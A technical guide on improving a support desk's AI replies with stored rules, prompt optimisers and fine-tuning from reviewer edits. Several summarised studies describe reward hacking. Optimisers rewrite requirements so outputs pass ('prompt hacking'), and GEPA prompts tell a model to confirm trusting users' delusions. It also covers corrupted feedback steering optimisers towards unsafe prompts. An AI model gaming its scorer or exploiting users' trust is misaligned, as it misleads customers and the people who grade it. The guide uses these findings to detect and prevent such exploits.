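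Models can also fail to check a note even when they could look up its correction. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six short notes from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two. One note warned against a targeted discount, but a later record had withdrawn the warning. Models looked up that note's source only about one time in five, and in three main tests they followed the outdated warning in 75–77% of cases. In the first of these tests, choosing the outdated note for one of the models' two lookups raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150. In a follow-up, telling models to prefer notes that limit an option when choosing what to look up worked just as well as choosing the lookup for them. The scenarios were artificial and don't show how often stored rules go out of date, but the results suggest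 that the desk should recheck its prohibitions first.

GitHub has built such checks into Copilot, its coding assistant. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes storing each fact with a reason and links to the lines of code that support it. Copilot checks those lines before using the fact. When engineers planted false facts with irrelevant or non-existent links, Copilot caught them in every test. An outdated rule whose source still looks relevant would be harder to catch. In live trials, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with this memory and 83% without it, though merging measures approval more directly than quality.

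Copilot also deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation. This keeps the store small, but use is a poor test of whether a rule is true. At a support desk, a rule about complaints to the regulator might go unused for months and still be essential. Staff might also rely on an outdated refund time every day. The desk should instead link each rule to its source and recheck it whenever the source changes. Rules that have no source document should have a fixed review date.

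### Who should be able to delete a rule

Copilot separates personal preferences from facts shared by everyone working on a repository. Users can delete their own preferences, but only repository owners can delete shared facts. GitHub (2026) announced in May that Copilot's permission requests now show which kind it is about to store. VS Code's documentation explains that asking the agent to forget an entry only marks it down, and that permanently deleting it requires the settings page.

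The desk could divide control of its rules in a similar way. Reviewers would control rules about their own style, and the person responsible for refund policy would approve and delete shared rules about refunds. Any reviewer should be able to report a shared rule but not delete it alone, because staff with an hourly quota have a reason to dislike a rule that makes them check the bank's refund time, even if the rule is right.

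Deleting a rule also means finding what came from it. Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* reports that agents cited their own earlier, mistaken notebooks as evidence and reused the results with more confidence. It also warns that a general rule can reveal confidential information even after the original conversation is gone. MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* documents a function that removes what a judge learned from chosen examples, but someone must first identify the bad ones. The desk should link every rule to the reviews it came from and the replies written under it. If the desk later trains a model on those replies, deleting the rule will not remove the rule's influence from the model's weights.

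## Tuning prompts automatically and checking the result

When staff turn comments into written rules, they have to guess which wording the model will follow. A prompt optimiser can test many wordings. The support desk gives it the current prompt, some past cases and a way to score drafts, and gets back a new, usually longer prompt.

### The common loop

Most optimisers repeat five steps:

1. Run the model with the current prompt on a few cases.
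2. Score each draft.
3. Ask a language model what went wrong in the weaker drafts.
4. Ask it to rewrite the prompt to fix those faults.
5. Score the new prompt and keep it if it does better.

Scoring is the hard part for the desk because it has reviewers' opinions only of old drafts, and each new prompt produces drafts that nobody has reviewed. The desk therefore needs an automatic scorer, such as a reward model, an LLM judge or a program that looks up refund dates. If that scorer has learned the reviewers' mistakes, the optimiser will find prompts that exploit them.

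### GEPA step by step

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. It divides the cases into a feedback set, which the optimiser can read, and a selection set, which it uses only for scores. It then works as follows:

1. Score the starting prompt on every case in the selection set and put it in a pool.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool to improve.
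3. Run it on a small random batch from the feedback set, and keep a trace of each run: the input, the model's reasoning, any searches it made and its output.
4. Collect a score and written feedback on each run. The feedback can be an error message, a list of unmet criteria or a human grader's explanation.
5. Show a language model the prompt, traces, scores and feedback, and ask it to diagnose the failures and write a better prompt. Agrawal and colleagues call this reflection.
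6. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score has risen, add the prompt to the pool and score it on the whole selection set. Otherwise discard it.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget of runs is spent, then return the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

Some systems have several prompts, for example one for searching the help documents and one for drafting the reply. GEPA changes one prompt at a time.

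The desk's comments would enter at step 4, where they are probably more useful than a score. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applied GEPA to an assistant that writes reports with citations. When the optimiser received separate feedback on whether each link worked, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, scores on new topics rose by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it received only the overall score, they fell by 0.021. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the difference makes sense, because a score of 0.4 doesn't show whether the date or the tone was wrong.

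The Pareto part of the name refers to step 2. Suppose the desk has three prompts and four selection cases.

| | Double charge | Lost parcel | Cancelled order | Complaint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.725 |
| Prompt B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.700 |
| Prompt C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

An optimiser that always revised the best prompt so far would keep working on A, and might never find what makes B good at complaints. GEPA instead lists every prompt that has the top score on at least one case, then removes any that another prompt on the list equals or beats on every case. It picks one of the remaining prompts at random, with probability proportional to the number of cases on which that prompt is best. Here it would pick A three times in four, B one time in four and C never. In a test on four tasks, this method raised the average score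 by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights using only scores. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
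| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Getting outside help without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed maths | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA scored 6 points higher than GRPO on average. It scored lower on competition maths, but the gap was only about two problems on a 30-problem test. GEPA also used up to 35 times fewer runs, a figure from the instruction-following task, where it found its best prompt after 678 runs and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's full searches took 3,936 runs on average, about a sixth of GRPO's total.

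The comparison doesn't show that changing prompts is generally better than changing weights. Some of GEPA's advantage may come from written feedback that GRPO never received, and the model was small. More usefully for the desk, GEPA only has to run the drafting model, so it works with models whose weights the supplier keeps private.

### Other ways to find a prompt

MIPROv2 relies more on examples. It collects outputs that matched known right answers, has a language model propose several instructions, and searches for the best combination of examples and instructions. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict which combinations are worth testing next. At the desk, the prompt might include several good past replies, which could help with tone but would add text to every request. In Agrawal's tests, GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's.

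TextGrad works backwards from an answer. A language model suggests how the answer should change, then suggests how the prompt should change to produce the revised answer, and finally rewrites the prompt. The name refers to the gradient, which in ordinary training shows which way to adjust each weight.

It isn't clear which optimiser is best. With GPT-4.1 mini, Agrawal and colleagues measured averages of 65.2 for GEPA, 59.1 for TextGrad and 58.7 for MIPROv2. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) tested the same three on nine reasoning tasks with GPT-4o and measured 87.0% for GEPA, 85.0% for TextGrad and 87.3% for MIPROv2, compared with 87.5% for their own optimiser, PrefPO. Each team's own method scored highest, and in the second study a ready-made prompt with three worked examples scored 82.9%. The desk should probably worry more about its scorer and test cases than about which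 optimiser to use.

PrefPO can work without known right answers. One language model sees outputs from two prompts, decides which better meets a set of written criteria and explains why. Another model then rewrites the losing prompt. The PrefPO paper describes a 2024 method by Lin and colleagues in which people make the comparisons. That method starts from a fixed list of prompts and chooses which two to compare next, so people can find a good one without comparing every pair. It would suit a desk whose reviewers already choose between two drafts in some cases. But it can't improve on the best prompt in the list, and reviewers may still prefer a confident draft to a correct one.

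Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025), in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, choose prompts while the system is in use. Their application summarises and sorts letters that the US public sends about projects under environmental review. Experts check only a few of its outputs. The system treats each prompt like a slot machine with unknown odds, and has to divide its attempts between the prompts that have done well and new ones. If L is a prompt's average loss so far (a measure of how bad its outputs were), then

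chance of using prompt i = e^(−βL_i) ÷ the sum of e^(−βL) over all the options.

One of the options is always "write a new prompt", and its assumed loss is the average loss of the prompts tried so far. A higher β makes the best prompts more likely to be chosen. Suppose reviewers have corrected 10% of the drafts from one prompt and 30% from another, and β is 10. The desk would use the first prompt 67% of the time, use the second 9% of the time, and write a new one 24% of the time.

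Experts can rate only some of the outputs needed to compare prompts, so an LLM judge rates the rest. The system selects the judge's own prompts to minimise the squared difference between its ratings and the experts' ratings of the same outputs. This is a sensible way to use scarce expert time, but Raab and colleagues evaluated the application without any human feedback, so their results don't show that the method works. The desk would also need to limit such a system to drafts that staff check before sending, because it tries new prompts on real cases.

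Another approach is to train the model that writes the prompts. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten attempts by another model and write a prompt for that model. The trained model's prompts beat those from GEPA and TextGrad on two of three benchmarks, although both optimisers used a much stronger model. The training relied on puzzles and planning problems that a program could mark, and a support desk has few questions of that kind.

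### One round at the support desk

Suppose experts at the desk have checked the facts in 300 past cases. The desk gives the optimiser 60 to read, uses 90 to choose between prompts and keeps 150 for a final test. Each draft scores zero if a program finds a wrong refund date; otherwise, an LLM judge scores it from 0 to 1. The current prompt tells the model to be polite and say when the refund will arrive.

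The first batch contains three cases.

| Case | Draft with the old prompt | Old score | Reviewer's comment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double charge, bank takes ten days | Promises five days | 0 | "Her bank takes ten days" | 0.9 |
| Cancelled order, bank takes five days | Promises five days, in the last paragraph | 0.7 | "Put the date first" | 0.9 |
| Refund to a bank that is not in the table | Promises five days | 0 | "We don't know this one, so offer to check" | 0.8 |

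The optimiser detects that the model gives every customer the standard period. It adds three instructions: look up the customer's bank before giving a date, offer to check when the bank is not in the table, and put the date in the first sentence. The average score on the batch rises from 0.23 to 0.87, so the new prompt is then tested on the 90 selection cases, where it scores 0.81 and the old one 0.74.

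After ten rounds, the best prompt scores 0.86 on the selection cases. On the 150 test cases, which were not used in the search, it scores 0.80 and the old prompt scores 0.73. The desk should expect an improvement of about 0.07, not the 0.12 measured on the selection cases.

Part of the difference is luck. If scores vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 90 cases has a standard error of about 0.03. Among ten equally good prompts with independent errors, the highest-scoring prompt would score about 0.05 above its true average. Testing every prompt on the same cases reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

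Lumer and colleagues saw a larger gap. Their best prompt gained 0.202 on the 24 tasks used for selection and 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. Almost half of the prompt was a list of training questions with their answers, but this does not explain the gap, because the prompt gained only 0.090 even on those questions. They conclude that the optimiser had mostly picked a prompt that scored well by chance, because it used too few tasks and an inconsistent judge. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that two prompts that tied on 24 examples differed by 8.3 points on 120 others.

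The desk should also put all cases about the same bank in the same set. Otherwise, a prompt could do well on the final test because tuning had written that bank's refund time into it. If staff change the prompt after seeing the test results, those 150 cases become selection cases and the desk needs new test cases.

### What the optimiser learns from feedback

TextGrad's name suggests that criticism moves a prompt in the right direction, as a gradient moves a model's weights. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* by giving optimisers wrong answers. If criticism worked like a gradient, wrong answers should have produced worse prompts.

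The researchers used expert-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. Training on wrong answers caused no significant drop in accuracy on any of them. Leaving the answers out made the prompts clearly worse only on the puzzles. The researchers also replaced TextGrad's chain of critiques with a single request to improve the prompt. The chain did better in one of six comparisons, with no clear difference in the other five.

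They attribute this to optimisers mostly adding general advice, such as to reason step by step, keep answers short or avoid concluding "unknown". *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a case consistent with this, in which GEPA raised a model's score on a set of maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, partly by adding instructions on how to format its answers. For example, the marking program required exact values, and some nearly correct answers had failed because they used decimals.

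These experiments could detect only large effects, and the versions that selected prompts on a separate set had just five runs each. Wrong answers may well cause smaller harm that the experiments missed. Still, the results mean that a rising score is poor evidence that the desk's feedback was correct. The desk could check by running the optimiser again with the reviewers' marks shuffled between drafts. If the score rises just as much, the optimiser has probably learned general habits and little about refunds.

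Wrong feedback can be more dangerous when it consistently favours the same behaviour. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, found that corrupted feedback steered optimisers towards unsafe prompts far more effectively than harmful inputs did. The wrong answers in Melcer's puzzles and arithmetic were random, so they didn't consistently favour any behaviour. Consistent errors don't always do harm, though. In the science questions, the wrong answer was always the option after the right one, and accuracy still showed no significant drop. Reviewers who keep approving confident mistakes are making a consistent error, and the desk can't count on the optimiser to ignore it. The desk should also restrict who can add feedback, and make sure the optimiser never treats text in a customer's message as a reviewer's comment.

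### Gaming the criteria

An optimiser can also raise the score by changing what the prompt asks for, which Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari call prompt hacking. They took 148 writing tasks with precise requirements that GPT-4o sometimes failed to meet, and had TextGrad and PrefPO rewrite each prompt until the model met them reliably. TextGrad changed one requirement from "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Other rewritten prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the original had allowed.

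| | Original prompts | TextGrad | PrefPO | PrefPO, told to make minimal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts a judge flagged for gaming the criteria | 12.8% | 85.8% | 37.2% | 31% |
| Average length relative to the original | 1 | 14.7 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Tasks on which all 20 attempts passed | – | 84.5% | 82.4% | 75.7% |

The judge was a language model, and it flagged one in eight of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the gap between the methods is more reliable than the percentages. PrefPO's developers ran the study, and they did not test GEPA or MIPROv2 for gaming. Some of the changes are fairly harmless, since a text of 65 sentences meets a requirement for at least 50, but they restrict the model in ways nobody asked for. A desk that scored replies on whether they apologised might get a prompt that demanded an apology in every paragraph.

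Prompt length also matters, because few people will read a very long prompt carefully. Telling PrefPO to make minimal changes halved the length of its prompts but lowered reliability by about seven points.

Optimisers may also break requirements that the score leaves out. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) gave GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad a prompt that asked for an answer in a fixed format, with valid citations and nothing else. The score covered only whether the answer was right. On questions that needed several documents, accuracy rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%. But between 14% and 47% of the responses contained no answer.

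The new prompts had led the model to write out its reasoning first, and it often reached the length limit before answering. When Han and Kim raised the limit from 200 tokens to 1,024, every response was complete and accuracy rose further, to between 55% and 64%. The citations were as good as before. But many responses still began with reasoning, which could break software that expected only the answer. At the support desk, the reasoning might go straight into the reply box.

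Searching the new prompts for the original requirements would not have revealed the problem, because the key phrase of each requirement was still there in 61 of 63 cases. Such a search can't detect new wording that weakens or contradicts a requirement, so someone still has to read the whole prompt. Han and Kim also tried a strict rule that rejected any prompt with more violations than the original. On these questions it rejected every new prompt, so all the gains in accuracy were lost.

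### Exploits in plain English

One advantage of prompts over weights is that people can read them. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll tested whether this helps catch reward hacking. They built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards.

| Task | What the reward favoured | The problem it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half with a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint if there was one, and otherwise answering correctly | Accidental clues in training data |
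| Simulated users with mistaken or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice before, but correcting those who had checked it | Training on feedback from people who like agreement |
| Chains of linked words, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", which the model then had to criticise | Hiding flaws from an LLM grader that read the criticism | Graders that believe confident claims |

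They trained models on these tasks with reinforcement learning, and separately used GEPA to write prompts for the same tasks. They then compared models that exploited the flaws about equally often, checking whether the trained models' visible reasoning mentioned the exploit and whether GEPA's prompt described it.

In all three tasks, most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation stated the exploit openly, and they did so more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did. One prompt for the second task told the model to search the user's history for signs of trust or scepticism. If the user tended to act on advice without checking it, the model was to confirm the user's suspicions and mention surveillance technology. If the user consulted professionals, the model was to explain that there was no scientific evidence. The trained models behaved similarly, but their reasoning very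 rarely mentioned the user's level of trust.

The researchers had expected this result, and they chose tasks in which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it first. A coding exploit that takes several steps of planning would be more likely to show up in a model's reasoning. But a support reply is closer to the tasks they chose, since a model can promise a firm date without any visible reasoning.

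The researchers then had a language model delete the passages that described the exploits. As expected, the flawed reward fell and the models exploited the flaws less often. The models also generally did better at what the researchers wanted. The prompts' useful instructions survived the editing. In the second task, for example, the edited prompt still included instructions to cite psychology and stress as explanations and to suggest seeing a therapist.

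In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so some strategies may be hard to put into words. Showing GEPA examples of the trained model's answers narrowed the gap.

Deleting the obvious passage doesn't always stop the behaviour either. In the first task, a prompt that called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy wrong answers more often when the hint looked like a marking program. In the second, a list of suggested jargon, including "quantum" and "RFID", was enough to make the model support users' delusions. Examples of bad behaviour had the same effect.

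The most serious limit for the desk is that a prompt only needs to describe behaviour the model doesn't already show. In an early version of the word task, the model tended to leave out criticism of its own work even before optimisation, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to do so. The researchers had to strengthen the original instructions before the exploit could appear in a prompt. If the desk's model already states dates too confidently, an optimiser can keep that habit without mentioning it in the new prompt, which will look harmless.

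### Reading a new prompt before release

The desk can turn these findings into a routine. It should take one person an hour or two if the prompt is reasonably short.

1. Compare the new prompt with the current one line by line, and trace each new instruction to the cases and comments that led to it. Delete sentences that make no difference to the score, because a shorter prompt is easier to check.
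2. Ask whether the desk would be happy for a customer to read each instruction. Look for anything about reviewers, scores or graders, and for instructions to sound certain, leave out doubts or treat trusting customers differently.
3. Compare every number, limit and banned word with the original requirement. If the policy says "within ten days" and the prompt says "always promise seven", find out why.
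4. Remove answers to particular cases, along with any customer details. Move general facts, such as a bank's refund time, to the help documents.
5. Read the examples and suggested vocabulary as carefully as the instructions, since either can bring back behaviour that the instructions no longer mention.
6. List the original prompt's requirements and test them on the new prompt's drafts, with a program where possible. Count drafts that hit the length limit, contain stray reasoning or fail to load in the reply box.
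7. Delete any suspicious passage and run both versions on the selection cases. If the judge's score falls but checked accuracy holds or improves, leave the passage out.
8. Correct the scorer that rewarded the exploit. Otherwise the next round of optimisation will probably find it again.
9. Have an expert check the facts in a random sample of the new drafts, including some that the judge scored highly. This is the only step that can catch a bad habit the model had from the start.
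10. Run the final test on the edited prompt, word for word as the desk will release it.

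## Updating model weights from edits and choices

Training on the desk's edits can change model behaviour that a new prompt would not, but nobody can tell what else has changed by reading the new weights. The desk also has to decide how to use each edit, because a corrected reply can serve as an example to imitate, a preference for the correction over the original, or a penalty on the original.

### Three readings of one edit

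In the refund case, let x be everything the model received, y the draft promising five days, and y′ the corrected reply promising ten. Let π(reply | x) be the probability of a reply under the model in training, and π_ref(reply | x) its probability under the model before training.

If the desk treats y′ as an answer to imitate, supervised fine-tuning minimises

loss = −log π(y′ | x).

The training loss is the sum of the losses for each word. Suppose that, at the date, the model gives "five" a 90% chance and the reviewer's correction, "ten", a 5% chance. Then "ten" adds 3.0 to the loss, while a word with a 90% chance adds only 0.1, so the date has the largest effect on training. But training also makes the other 79 words more likely, including any mistake the reviewer missed.

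If the desk treats the edit as a preference for y′ over y, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]).

Each fraction shows how much training has raised or lowered a reply's probability, and the loss falls as the corrected reply's fraction rises relative to the draft's. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Before training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, raising "ten" to 20% and lowering "five" to 70% reduces the loss to 0.61. Words shared by both replies have little effect because they change both fractions by about the same factor.

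The desk can also treat the edit as a cost, here one word in 80, or 0.0125. It trains a model to predict the edit cost of any draft, then uses reinforcement learning to minimise the average of

predicted cost + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

over the drafts that the model writes. The term with β penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. If reviewers correct 60% of drafts with this mistake, its average cost is 0.0075. With β at 0.1, the policy that minimises the formula would still promise five days about 17 times as often as ten, compared with 18 times before training. If the desk set the cost of correcting a wrong date at 1, "ten" would become about 22 times as likely as "five".

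The methods also differ in how they treat drafts that reviewers send unchanged. In the running example, staff approve 8,400 drafts a week, of which 800 are flawed. Imitation trains the model to copy the flawed drafts, and the cost method counts them as successes. DPO uses none of them, because an unedited draft makes no preference pair, but for the same reason the model learns nothing from the 7,600 sound drafts.

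### When DPO makes both replies less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. In the refund case, the loss would also fall, to 0.65, if the probability of "ten" dropped to 4% and that of "five" to 30%, leaving 66% for other answers, such as "seven".

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can do serious harm. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. In another experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

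The risk is highest when the model's internal representations of the two replies are similar. Measures based on the replies' wording did not identify the dangerous pairs. Removing the pairs with the most similar internal representations prevented the fall in refusals and worked better than adding an imitation loss.

Light edits also have an advantage. *DCRM* (2025) proposes that training works better when useful differences make up a large share of all differences between two replies. The refund pair differs only in the date, so it is close to ideal by that standard. The desk should use such pairs but check during training that the corrected replies are becoming more likely.

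### From edits to the Bradley–Terry model

The theory behind DPO assumes that people choose between two drafts according to the Bradley–Terry model. A reviewer who edits a draft never makes such a choice. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) sets out when DPO is still justified.

They define the best policy, π*, as the one that minimises expected edit cost plus the penalty for drifting. It gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(−c/β), where c is the reply's expected edit cost. Let q(A→B) be the chance that a user given reply A turns it into reply B. The main assumption, which they call the balance equation, is

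q(A→B) / q(B→A) = π*(B) / π*(A).

If the best policy is 30 times as likely to write B as A, users must edit A into B 30 times as often as they edit B into A.

A record in which B beats A arises when the model writes A and the user changes it to B. The opposite record arises when the model writes B and the user changes it to A. Among all records that contain both replies, the share in which B wins is therefore

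π_ref(A) q(A→B) / [π_ref(A) q(A→B) + π_ref(B) q(B→A)].

Substituting the balance equation and the formula for π* cancels every π_ref, which leaves

P(B beats A) = σ((c(A) − c(B)) / β).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with a low edit cost in place of a high score.

Misra and colleagues also assume that a user has at least a chance γ of turning any draft into the best reply. They then derive upper limits on each method's error, or how far it falls short of the best policy. Halving the part of the error that data can reduce takes about four times as many records for all three methods.

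| Method | What limits it | When it suits the data |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Up to 1 − γ of the original model's distance from the best policy may remain, however many records there are | Users usually fix everything |
| DPO | It needs more data if the edited pairs cover few of the replies that the trained model might write | Users fix only some faults, but the pairs are varied |
| Reinforcement learning on cost | It needs more data if edit cost is hard to predict or the original model rarely writes the best replies | Edit cost follows a simple pattern |

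Imitation has this limit because when a user fixes only half the faults, the model copies the half-fixed reply. The limit for reinforcement learning does not depend on the balance equation, but "best" here means the lowest edit cost after allowing for drift. A policy could meet that standard and still make mistakes that reviewers don't correct.

### Letting edit cost choose the policy

Since no method is best for every kind of user, Misra and colleagues train several policies and choose between them during use. They call this late ensembling. The choice falls to a bandit algorithm, which has to find the cheapest of several options while paying for each trial. It tries each policy once, then always picks the one with the lowest value of

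average edit cost so far − k √(log t / N),

where t is the number of replies so far, N is the number from that policy and k sets how much to explore. Suppose k is 0.1 and the desk has sent 100 replies. A policy used 60 times with an average cost of 0.20 gets 0.172. One used ten times with an average of 0.23 gets 0.162, so the algorithm tries it again in case its early results were unlucky.

In the experiments, a language model simulated the user in the email and summary tasks that Gao and colleagues had devised for CIPHER. Thorough users edited each draft to meet all their hidden preferences, while partial users edited for only a few of them each time. The training sets had 10,000 emails or 20,000 summaries. All the tests used thorough users and measured the edit distance as a share of the draft's length.

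| Policy | Summaries, trained on thorough users | Summaries, trained on partial users | Emails, trained on thorough users | Emails, trained on partial users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choosing among the three trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

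As the theory predicts, imitation did much worse on summaries when the training edits were partial. DPO did better than imitation in three of the four cases, but on summaries from thorough users it did worse than no training. It tended to repeat itself until it reached the length limit, and its score was this low even after the researchers tried several settings and cut off the repetition.

The bandit unsurprisingly never had the lowest cost, because it uses worse policies for some replies. Its worst gap from the best method was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for adding the two losses together, a difference too small to matter. The main benefit came from combining imitation and preference, and the bandit mostly protects against choosing the wrong method.

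Because of the cost, the researchers did not test reinforcement learning, and they left a study with real people to future work. The hidden preferences concerned style, such as bullet points or a professional greeting, so the results provide little evidence about factual corrections.

At the support desk, the bandit could easily choose badly. In the earlier example, reviewers corrected fewer drafts from the version that made more convincing mistakes (10% versus 16%). If the edits were of similar size, the bandit would settle on that version.

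### Edits by real reviewers

The refund case violates the balance equation. With β at 0.1, the best policy by Misra's definition promises five days 17 times as often as ten, so for the equation to hold, reviewers would have to change "ten" to "five" 17 times as often as the reverse. Real reviewers would almost never make that change. A β of about 0.001 would fit this edit, but it would treat a rewritten greeting as a severe error. DPO may still learn the right number of days, because the pair favours the right reply, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

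The equation works less well for faults that take more effort to fix. A reviewer may correct a date in two seconds but leave a muddled explanation of the refund policy because rewriting it would take five minutes. The theory still holds if reviewers rarely make such repairs, as long as they even more rarely turn a clear explanation into a muddled one. But if nobody ever makes these repairs, the records contain no good explanation to learn from.

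Professional translation offers some evidence from real edits. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian translations that people had checked. On Russian, preference training alone, using a method related to DPO, scored 89.7 out of 100 on an automatic quality measure, while imitation scored 95.3. Imitation followed by training on both the imitation and preference losses scored 95.9. Before training, the model often translated its instructions instead of the text, so it gave good translations a low probability. Preference training can teach a model to rank two such translations correctly without making either one likely.

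Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, found the opposite problem at Amazon. They wanted to improve a new translation model using 24,000 Hindi translations that people had corrected, but an older system had written the drafts. The corrections stayed close to those drafts, with 55% nearer to the old system's version and only 24% nearer to the new model's.

An LLM judge checked the new model's translations for seven kinds of fault. Imitating the edits raised the share that passed every check by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO made no clear difference. The researchers' own method, StalePO, makes both the old draft and its correction less likely, but reduces the draft's likelihood more, while keeping the model close to its own translations. It raised the pass rate by 14.9 points, and professional translators measured a gain of 13.8 points. But the share of translations they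 passed for accuracy fell by 3.5 points, because the model sometimes simplified too much.

The two studies are consistent if imitating edits helps mainly when the edits are better than what the model already writes. Before reusing old edits on a new drafting model, the desk could have experts compare a few hundred corrected replies with the new model's drafts, without knowing which is which. It should also measure how much reviewers edit the new model's drafts in fresh reviews, because in Dhaipule and colleagues' tests, the two methods that raised the pass rate most also produced the replies furthest from the old corrections.

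### Learning from edits that only improve

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, start from a weaker assumption. In coactive learning, an edited reply doesn't have to be good, only better than the draft. If R is the reply's true quality as the user sees it, an edit is useful when

R(edit) − R(draft) ≥ α × [R(best reply) − R(draft)] − ξ.

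Suppose a draft deserves 4 out of 10, the best possible reply 9 and the edited reply 6. The edit achieves two of the five possible points, so α is 0.4. The term ξ allows for edits that fall short of this or make the reply worse. The average gap between the model's replies and the best ones is then at most

(average ξ + average error in ranking drafts against edits) / α.

Small improvements therefore slow learning but don't prevent it, and halving α doubles the limit. More training can reduce the ranking error but not ξ. If the reviewer leaves that draft at 4, ξ has to be 2, so missed faults limit what the desk can guarantee.

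The CoRLL algorithm updates the model as edits arrive. It generates one or more drafts, shows the user the one it scores highest, stores the edit as a preference pair and takes a small DPO step after each batch. In simulations, a trained "expert" model played the user. CoRLL learned even when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of a summary. In another version, the expert wrote several new summaries and returned the one that improved least on the draft. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% when the expert had only chosen between two drafts.

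In a smaller test with film reviews, CoRLL kept improving even when about 40% of the pairs favoured the worse text. These mistakes were mild, because the simulation usually picked the best of the texts that were worse than the draft. The result may not hold for a desk whose reviewers repeatedly prefer a confident false promise, which is a larger and more consistent error.

### Training on teachers' choices

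In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech tested preference training with people doing their normal work. Teaching assistants on a university probability course saw two AI-written comments on each student's answer while grading. They could send one, edit one or write their own. Sending a comment unchanged made one preference pair. Sending an edited or new comment made two pairs, because it counted as better than both suggestions.

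After each assignment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on about 1,400 pairs, which took seven hours on three graphics processors. The new model then wrote one of the two suggestions for the next assignment, and GPT-4o wrote the other. The system ran in two terms, each with around 300 students.

Ten current and former course staff compared comments from the DPO model and GPT-4o on work the DPO model had not seen, without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the DPO model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%, and found neither suitable in 3% of cases. They also rated the DPO model's comments as more insightful than those of an earlier version trained only by imitation (3.13 against 2.82 out of 5). Some found its comments wordy or awkward.

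This is good evidence that a small model can learn a particular team's preferences from a modest number of choices. It doesn't show that updating weights works better than tuning a prompt, since nobody tuned GPT-4o's prompt on the same records. The evaluators judged which comments suited their teaching, but the study did not measure whether students learned more.

During the course, assistants wrote their own comments for 49% to 71% of answers in the four rounds without technical faults. In the last round, they chose the DPO model's comments twice as often as GPT-4o's (27.5% against 13.8%) but still wrote 58.7% themselves. Each problem had a single grader and the problems changed every round, so these figures can't show a trend. They do show that reviewers can prefer one model's comments to another's and still use neither for most answers.

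### Choosing between rules, prompts and weights

| | Rules and stored facts | Prompt | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | One checked comment | A few hundred checked cases | Usually a thousand or more edits or choices |
| Access to the weights | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, unless the supplier offers fine-tuning |
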